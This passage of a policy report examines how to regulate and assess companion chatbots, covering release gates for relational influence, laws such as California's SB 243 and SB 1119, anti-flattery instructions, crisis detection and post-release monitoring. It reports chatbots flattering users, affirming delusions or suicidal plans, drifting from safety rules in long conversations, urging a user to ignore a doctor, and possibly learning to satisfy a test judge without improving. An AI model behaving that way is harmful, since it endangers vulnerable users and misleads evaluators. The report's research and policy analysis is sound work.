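If the argument is right, assessors can't rely on users' approval to decide whether a system passes, because the relationship may have influenced that approval too. Kirk and colleagues want safety research to study real people in natural settings and to treat their psychological responses as a main result. Their paper is a good reason to measure relational influence separately, but they don't propose a pass mark, and they acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a legitimate change of preference from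 undue influence.

They also expect the problem to grow as systems become more personalised and able to do more tasks for their users. Greater capability could therefore deepen a user's relationship with a chatbot, although they cite ELIZA as evidence that people can become attached to a program with almost no capability.

### Features that build a relationship

The third design applies to the product and needs no test of the model. Its criteria are whether a chatbot has a persona, remembers its users, pursues romance, admits children, allows long sessions or has many users. A regulator can check most of these before release, and they would apply to a small, weak companion app that no frontier safety framework covers.

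JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for a Virginia state commission on technology, recommends that legislators target design features rather than content. It associates emotional harm with features including sycophancy, human-like design, techniques that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them. It also argues that a separate legal category for companions makes little sense, since people use general assistants for companionship too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) also looks for the sources of harm in product traits, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship.

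JCOTS acknowledges that there is little scientific evidence that any individual feature causes harm across a population. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, memory had little effect on attachment. Restricting features also has a downside, since a chatbot without memory can't recall that a user was suicidal last week. Having one of these features is therefore a better reason to test a product than to ban it.

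### How laws already use these features

Several governments have adopted or proposed some version of this design.

| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts; reminders every three hours that it isn't human |
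| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, amended in September 2026 | A chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | A published suicide protocol; a notice if users could mistake it for a human; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 | The same kind of chatbot, mainly where it admits under-18s | Risk assessment before release; limits on memory, time and flattery; independent audits |
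| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In application since February 2025 | Manipulation, or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | A ban |
| China's draft measures | Published in December 2025 | AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally | Age checks; guardian consent for minors; no content that encourages suicide or self-harm |
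| Australia's online safety code | Applies to companion chatbots since March 2026 | Services that could expose children to sexual, violent or self-harm material | Risk assessment; age checks and content limits where needed |

In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) sort such rules into three groups: "locks and blocks" that restrict access or content, measures that address the relationship itself, and duties that make providers accountable. They find Australia's code strong on access and accountability but in need of more measures that address relationships. OpenAI's policies address unhealthy relationships but offer little transparency or accountability.

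It is hard to define chatbots by the relationships they form. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. JCOTS reports concerns that these exemptions could leave out mainstream chatbots. Before the bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill could reach too far, covering study aids and financial coaching bots. A general assistant like ChatGPT seems to meet the definition, since people don't use it only for work.

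SB 243 would have done little to stop chatbots from agreeing with users. Its suicide protocol deals with content about suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot could comply and still confirm a user's belief that his mother was poisoning him. New York's law has the same gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors, but the main protection was a reminder every three hours to take a break.

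SB 1119 goes much further. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from age 16. It must also send no push notifications and stop after one hour in a session or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory ban exempts information needed for the child's safety, which avoids the worst harm that removing memory could cause.

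The law, officially named "Adam's Law", also requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from using excessive flattery, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The measures must also address replies that discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to an appropriate adult. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him in this way when he wanted his family to find a sign of his distress.

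An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 might trigger a new assessment under SB 1119. The bill counts an update as a substantial modification if it materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance, and a sudden rise in flattery arguably does. Under OpenAI's own framework, more flattery alone is not a reason to retest a model.

The law has weak points too. It sets no numerical limit on flattery or on how often a chatbot may fail. Psychological harm counts only if it would be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", which could exclude an unusually vulnerable child. SB 1119 also deletes the duties that SB 243 set for known minors. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but the main replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, so children could lose the break reminders for six months unless another provision delays the deletion.

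SB 1119 protects children, but most of the people harmed in the known incidents were adults. Adults benefit only if a company chooses to apply the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages.

A much stricter California bill from 2025, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Every fluent chatbot is capable of this, so the bill could have amounted to a ban for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119 as part of a package on social media and chatbots (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). Children's groups supported SB 1119 and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to a California legislative committee analysis.

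Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers adults and applies to models of any size or ability. But it protects people whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Psychosis might count as a disability, but it is less clear that loneliness or a recent break-up would qualify. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities emerge during the interaction, so a law that relies on stable categories can miss them. Eugene Torres had no known history of illness that would have put him in such a category before he asked ChatGPT about simulation theory. Outside Article 5, Fraser and colleagues note, EU law had treated companions as a low-risk use of AI, subject only to basic transparency duties.

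China's draft puts more emphasis on the relationship. Asia Times reports that regulators describe its aim as "emotional safety". The draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It would also require a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

### Product-safety and consumer law

The last design makes companies pay for defective products and misleading claims, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a chatbot. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) reports that some product liability scholars would hold companies responsible for companions that foster dependence or fail to warn vulnerable users of known risks. The law would apply to any chatbot, however weak, and nobody would have to predict the harm.

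Product liability law works best when a product malfunctions. A toaster that catches fire is clearly defective, but a companion chatbot that a lonely user can't bear to leave may be working as its maker intended. fathomai points out in *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* that the business model may depend on deepening the attachment that does the harm. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes a proposal by the scholar Huntington to borrow ideas of vulnerability and care from family law, which already protects people in unequal relationships. Fraser and colleagues also want a general duty of care, because a list of specific harms will always leave some out.

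Lawsuits are also slow and require proof of what caused the harm. The Raines sued in August 2025 and were still waiting for a trial in December 2026. A law with specific duties, such as SB 243, makes such a case somewhat easier because the family can point to a duty the company broke. SB 243 lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, but the injury must result from the violation, so the family would still have to show that a missing safeguard made a difference.

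The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for a family to sue. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots. According to JCOTS, the FTC asked what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots acting as companions, limit harm to children, and tell users and parents about the risks. That inquiry accused nobody of breaking the law. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so it isn't mainly about chatbots agreeing with users.

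Consumer law is useful as a backstop, especially for harms nobody thought to test for. If it were the only gate, every new chatbot would reach the public, and someone would have to connect it with any harm afterwards. JCOTS compares this with social media, where voluntary commitments did little and a lack of company data delayed action for years.

### Three systems scored

In this invented example, an assessor rates systems from 0 to 10 for dangerous capability and for relational influence. A system needs extra safeguards before release if it scores at least 7 for capability or at least 6 for relational influence.

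| System | Capability | Relational influence | Sum | Capability gate only | Separate gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app with 200,000 teenage users | 1 | 9 | 10 | Passes | Stopped for relational influence |
| Frontier coding model sold to firms | 8 | 1 | 9 | Stopped | Stopped for capability |
| General assistant with a billion users | 8 | 7 | 15 | Stopped | Stopped for both |

The capability gate passes the companion app and stops the general assistant only because of skills such as hacking. If the developer then makes the assistant harder to use for hacking, the developer can release it without changing how it treats a user with delusions.

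The assistant's 7 for relational influence should reflect the people who use it for companionship or emotional support, even though most people use it for ordinary tasks. JCOTS cites a survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. If only 1% of the assistant's users did so, that would be 10 million people, 50 times as many as use the companion app.

Adding the scores lets a low score offset a high one. With a limit of 12, the companion app and the coding model both pass for this reason. To stop both, the assessor would have to lower the limit to 9. That would also stop a school tutor that scored 5 for capability and 5 for relational influence, although it is well below both separate limits.

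Giving the scores different weights doesn't help. The tutor's scores are at least as high as this mixture of the other two systems:

4/7 × (8, 1) + 3/7 × (1, 9) ≈ (5, 4.4)

If the coding model and the companion app both score at or above the limit on a weighted sum, any mixture of them does too. The tutor scores at least as high as the mixture, so the gate also stops it, whatever the weights.

The two dangers also need different safeguards. A session limit might help a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot all evening, but preventing a cyberattack calls for measures such as protecting the coding model from theft.

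Relational influence therefore needs its own limit, which a good capability result can't offset. The best gate combines three of the designs: product features determine which chatbots must take a test, measured behaviour determines whether they pass, and consumer law covers what the test misses. The capability thresholds can still include a manipulation level for unusually persuasive models.

Such a gate would have required a test of the Chai bot because it had a persona and held open-ended personal conversations. No test results exist for it, but the messages published in the press suggest it would have done badly. GPT-4o would have needed a test because of its memory and how many users it had, and it would have failed any limit below 36.7% on endorsing delusions. With limits of 5%, GPT-5.4 would have passed on delusions but failed on romantic interest, which it expressed in 21.1% of relevant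 replies. Whether a chatbot should fail for flirting with an adult is partly a question about values.

### Objections

A second gate leaves the thresholds for biological weapons unchanged, and it mostly needs psychologists rather than virologists. Some people still worry that work on chatbots will take attention from larger catastrophes, because executives and legislators have limited time and US states considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026. California, at least, acted on both issues. According to the Associated Press, Newsom signed laws on independent evaluation of AI models the day before he signed the chatbot package. If a developer had to choose, preventing an attack that could kill millions should come first. The tests described here are cheap enough that a large developer is unlikely to face that choice.

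The objection about adults' freedom is harder to answer. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) cites research suggesting that companions can reduce short-term anxiety, particularly for people without access to therapy, and reports that about 3.8 million adults in the UK are chronically lonely. Fraser and colleagues say that most users know their companion isn't a person, and that the evidence doesn't support the stereotype of users as socially deficient. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as to speak. JCOTS notes a concern that this right could limit restrictions on chatbots' design, but says it is too early to know whether anyone will challenge the state laws in court on these grounds.

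A report from Fudan University questions whether users can still count as rational actors if a companion chatbot gradually weakens their ability to decide for themselves. The same argument could justify letting the state choose people's friends and spouses, who also change what people want, and few would accept that. A narrower gate for adults can leave them free to choose a romantic companion with a long memory, but require the developer to stop it from endorsing delusions or plans for suicide. Few users would ask for such endorsements in advance. Time limits and bans on memory are easier to justify for children.

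Assessment requirements can burden small developers, and a three-person company might not be able to afford an independent audit. A bill considered in Virginia would have covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, but this could exempt the kind of small companion app whose users face the highest individual risk. SB 1119 takes a better approach by letting a company use one assessment for a group of comparable chatbots, or reuse one it made for another law. Regulators could also provide a free standard test, so that small companies would do less paperwork but meet the same limits.

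The measures are immature, too. Human graders often disagree about individual replies, and the tests give conflicting results for some models. Zhu and colleagues describe evaluations as fragmented and note that abrupt refusals can cause distress, so a strict limit could do harm. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study by the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, found much higher failure rates on test sets than in real conversations. It favours continuous checks over certification by benchmark. The maker has an interest in that conclusion, but a difficult test will produce more failures than ordinary use.

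These problems rule out a precise limit, but a regulator could still set a generous one. Even a test that can't reliably distinguish 4% from 6% can distinguish 1.2% from 36.7%. The regulator could start by blocking only the chatbots with the worst results, require companies to publish results for the rest, and tighten the limits as the tests improve. Similarly, JCOTS recommends reviewing the effects of any new law because most of these policies haven't been tested yet.

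## Choose safeguards and watch for harm after release

Even with a good release test, some chatbots that reach the public will agree with users when doing so is dangerous. Developers therefore also need safeguards in the product and a way to notice when those safeguards fail.

Each safeguard interrupts only part of the process that leads to harm: the chatbot's affirmation, its consistency with its earlier replies, the user's isolation from people who might object, or the move from belief to action.

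### Training and instructions against flattery

The most direct safeguard is to stop the chatbot from affirming dangerous beliefs or plans. A developer can do this by changing the model's training or by adding an instruction to every conversation. But a model trained or instructed not to flatter people may also stop comforting them.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. It used 500 scenarios, written for the study, in which a language model plays a user and pressures the chatbot over five messages. Of these, 390 test whether the chatbot gives in. The other 110 test whether it acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves decisions to the user. For example, if a man's friends have humiliated him for believing the earth is flat, a good reply tells him it is round and also takes the humiliation seriously.

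The researchers tested eight current models with an ordinary instruction, then with one that put accuracy first. With the ordinary instruction, the share of conversations in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The accuracy instruction lowered the rate for every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But failures of support rose for all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant for five.

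| Model | Support failures, ordinary instruction | Support failures, accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

About half of the support failures under the accuracy instruction were severe, compared with about a third of the original sycophancy failures. An assessor who scored only sycophancy would have judged the instruction a clear success.

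Better wording avoids most of this drawback. The researchers wrote a third instruction that asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more, to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the four models had more than two support failures in 110 conversations. But the researchers had tuned the instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

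The failure rates are also higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This selection matters less when comparing instructions, since they tested every instruction on the same scenarios.

Making a companion chatbot warmer does not necessarily make it more supportive. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots on simulated users who confide more only if the chatbot has earned it. In the paper's illustration, a user is afraid of getting married. The warmest-sounding reply tells her that her fear is normal and that the couple will be happy, and she withdraws. The most common failure among the chatbots was offering surface warmth instead of real support. Many were also weak at challenging users well, and chatbots built for role play ranked near the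 bottom.

Developers can change an instruction quickly, but a persona or a long conversation can easily pull the model away from it. The effects of training will probably last longer, but Pulipaka and colleagues note that nobody has yet established a reliable way to train sycophancy out. They also advise against training models on their test, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge without behaving better. The simulations of delusional spirals showed that even accurate replies can mislead if the chatbot selects which facts to report.

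### Crisis detection in long conversations

Crisis detection works later, after the user has formed a belief or plan but before they act on it. The model, or a separate program called a classifier, looks for signs of danger and changes or blocks the reply if it finds any.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated a message's severity and let it through.

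Outside testers have also seen chatbots reverse good advice in a companion app. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held one long conversation with each of five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged the user from abruptly stopping an antidepressant. Two later supported a plan to come off it under the chatbot's supervision, and one urged the user to ignore the doctor. Five conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that this can happen without anyone attacking a character's safeguards.

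Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures they could trace to a specific reply came after the first one. But each conversation had five replies, so 80% would have come after the first even if failures were spread evenly. The *DelusionEval* replays are better evidence that conversation length matters, because longer histories made models less likely to discourage harm.

OpenAI says that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It measured the change in three ways.

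| Problem | Estimated fall in poor replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in poor replies rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies on hard test cases, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved, so the update probably helped, but the size of the improvement is less certain. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the hard test cases, which the company had built around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Almost any new model would look better on cases chosen because the old one failed. The clinicians found smaller gains, even though they compared the update with an older model, and they disagreed with each other about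 roughly a quarter of the replies.

OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, in a test where users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The result shows that the model kept refusing to supply means (step 3 of the four-step scale), but it is weak evidence of whether the model would affirm a decision to die.

Newer models have not improved steadily. OpenAI now tests its models in long conversations with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on that August's ChatGPT update, gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for Plus and Pro subscribers. In these tests, 9.9% of Sol's replies broke the self-harm rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released Sol because it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users.

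OpenAI has also tried to help ChatGPT remember signs of danger from earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about these signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. Safe replies rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the danger emerged across several conversations. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 56%, for example, or from 70% to 97%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger.

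The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, but not delusions. They might have helped in Adam Raine's case but would not have helped Allan Brooks, who was deluded and, in the published account, never suicidal.

### Limits on length and memory, breaks and reminders

Ending a conversation interrupts the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Brooks's case shows why this could work, since Gemini responded skeptically to his theory when given it without the conversation history. There seems to be no published trial of session limits with people in distress. A limit can fail if the user opens another app, or pastes the old persona into a new conversation, as one participant in the chat-log study did. It can also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

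Deleting memory has a similar effect between conversations. Safety summaries suggest that a product could keep the warning signs while discarding the persona and the shared story.

Break reminders mainly address lost sleep and long hours. ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions, but OpenAI has not published their effect on how long people stay or how they feel. Users can quickly dismiss the reminders, and other product features may also work against them. Hengesbach and Winters found that Character.AI left timestamps out of its chats and sent emails inviting users to return.

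Reminders that the chatbot isn't human are meant to reduce the user's trust in its agreement. They are probably the weakest safeguard here. Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with "Big sis Billie" began with such a warning, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. In the simulations, even users who knew about sycophancy could spiral.

### Referral and trusted contacts

Referral puts users back in touch with people they have stopped talking to, whose doubts can counter the chatbot's agreement. That is a good reason to expect referral to help, but companies mostly report how often they refer people, as OpenAI did in Adam Raine's case, not how many get help. A referral does little if the chatbot goes back to agreeing in its next reply, and it can even support a delusion, as it did in Stein-Erik Soelberg's case.

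An alert to a trusted contact doesn't depend on the user making the call. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
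4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and advice on how to check in, but no transcript.

Human review should reduce false alarms, and the user keeps some privacy. But the alert covers only self-harm, and it can't work if the monitoring misses the danger. Users also need someone to nominate, and the loneliest may have nobody. A man who thinks his mother is spying on him won't choose her. Some people may confide less once they know that staff might read their messages. OpenAI has not published figures on how many people signed up or whether the alerts prevented any harm.

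### Age limits

An age limit reduces children's exposure by keeping them away from the product or giving them a more restricted version. In October, OpenAI (2025) was building a system to predict which users are under 18 and move them to a more protected version of ChatGPT. The company has since trained its models to refuse romantic role play with teenagers and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

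The restricted version still makes mistakes. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests for under-18s, the share of acceptable replies about eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, so almost one in five hard cases still got an unacceptable reply. Replies about emotional reliance did not improve. Age prediction will also treat some teenagers as adults.

Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and cap their use at two hours a day, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The ban removes the kind of conversation in which the alleged harm to Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta took place. It doesn't protect adults, or stop teenagers from lying about their age or moving to an app with fewer safeguards. There seem to be no published data on what happened to the teenagers who lost access.

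### Withdrawal as a harm of its own

A safeguard that removes a companion can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Young users responded to Character.AI's announcement with panic and grief, and Psychiatric Times quotes the fear of "losing the only 'person' who listens".

Replika's users had been through something similar in 2023, when an update abruptly changed how their companions behaved and blocked erotic role play. Keeman and Keeman summarise two studies of the reactions. In one, from Harvard Business School, users described feelings of loss and betrayal much like those after a breakup. About 37% called their Replika a partner, and users rated their relationship with it as more satisfying than most of their human ones. The other found reactions that resembled grief, and less trust in the companion afterwards.

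OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, then temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after protests. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of people objected under the hashtag #keep4o, calling the model warm and its successors cold or soulless.

In Keeman and Keeman's tests, two later models gave somewhat riskier advice than GPT-4o but scored about the same for empathy. The users' loss could still be real. The tests used fixed scripts and no shared history, so they could not measure a relationship built over a year, and people may miss a particular voice even if its replacement is equally kind.

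Public protests can't show how common or how lasting the distress is. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 experienced companion users through a week of daily chats and then a week without them. Depression scores fell during the first week in the two groups with the most symptoms, then rose again in one of them after the chats stopped. The rise could be a withdrawal effect, but that group had only ten people and the study had no comparison group. The statistics for the rise are also inconsistent, because a Z of 1.05 would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040.

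Users' distress at losing a dangerous model is a reason to plan its withdrawal, but it doesn't justify keeping the model. Doctors reduce some drugs gradually because stopping suddenly causes harm, and a developer could similarly give notice, let people save their conversations, and offer human support to heavy users. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps. Acting early probably matters more, because attachment grew with use in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. A developer who notices a problem in the first week can replace the model before many people depend on it.

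### Monitoring after release

Drug regulators' approach to side effects also suits chatbots. Regulators don't expect trials to reveal every side effect, because rare harms appear only when millions of people take a drug, so they keep collecting reports after approval and look for patterns.

A useful log entry includes the exact model version, the standing instructions, the persona and memory settings, the length of the conversation and how many hours the user spent with the chatbot that week. It should also show whether the chatbot agreed, elaborated, supplied means or introduced the idea. If the chatbot referred the user to help, the entry should include the next few replies.

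The developer should also review a random sample of conversations, because checking only the messages a filter flags can mean spending most of the review on the users least likely to need it. Deng and colleagues ran every exchange in their study through an OpenAI filter for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence. It flagged 24% of exchanges with the psychologically healthiest users but only 9% of those with the most distressed group. Most of the flags were for violence or harassment, which are common in role play.

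**What triggers a review.** Drug regulators often compare how large a share of the reports about one product mentions a particular harm:

reporting ratio = share of reports about this version that mention the harm ÷ the same share for other versions

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 complaints about a new version mention a reinforced delusion, compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about older versions. The ratio is 3% ÷ 1% = 3. Under a common rule in drug safety, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test supports it. But a news story can cause the same jump, and people seldom complain while a chatbot is flattering them.

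A chatbot company can do better than this because it has the conversations. It could sample 10,000 long conversations from the old version and 10,000 from the new one, and count those in which the chatbot affirms a delusion or a plan for suicide. If the count rose from 100 to 150, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 comparisons. That should be enough to start a review, even if nobody has complained.

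Tests with simulated users and measurements on real users can disagree, as they did for self-harm before the August 2026 release. OpenAI explains that live measurements show how common a problem is, while its tests come closer to the worst case because they use very long conversations seeded with bad replies. The results could therefore both be right. But people in a delusional spiral have long, bad conversations like these, and a short trial on ordinary users would include few of them. When the results disagree, the developer should check the longest live conversations separately before relying on the average.

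In the United States, drug makers must tell the regulator about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug caused it. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the EU's duty to report serious incidents, but it applies only to makers of the most capable models, so it doesn't cover a small companion app built on a weak model.

American rules are less useful for this kind of harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report catastrophic incidents and loss of control, so one suicide after months of a chatbot agreeing with the user would not normally qualify. Under SB 243, as passed in 2025, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but not what the chatbot wrote next or what happened to the user.

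A developer can do more than the law requires by giving a panel of outside clinicians and statisticians a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and letting the panel publish its findings. Users would need to know in advance that their conversations could be shared this way. All five Character.AI "therapists" told Hengesbach and Winters that their conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data.

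If a new version clearly affirms delusions or suicidal plans more often than the one it replaced, the developer should go back to the old one immediately. It doesn't need to wait for a death or for proof that the new version caused harm, because the old version is still available and few people have grown attached to the new one.

Developers should usually try smaller steps before withdrawing a model that people have used for months. The developer can close it to new users, switch off the persona, or send risky conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI has done since 2025. If it makes the change for a random half of users first, it also learns whether the change works. If these steps don't bring the rate down to the limit it set before release, it should withdraw the model. But if a chatbot is helping someone prepare a suicide or an attack, the developer should stop that conversation immediately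 and get a person involved.

### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

- The longest test conversation is shorter than an evening's use.
- The assessor tested the bare model, but people use it with a persona, memory and hidden instructions.
- The report counts hotline messages as successes without checking the replies that followed.
- Evidence that the chatbot refuses to describe methods stands in for evidence that it won't endorse the decision.
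- Sycophancy fell, and nobody checked whether the replies became cold.
- The only warning signal is complaints, or ratings from the users whom the chatbot is flattering.
- The results cover average users and leave out the heaviest ones.
- A claim of progress compares scores from different documents. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 for self-harm in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and 0.839 in the company's report three months later.
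- Nobody wrote down, before release, which result would make the company withdraw the model.
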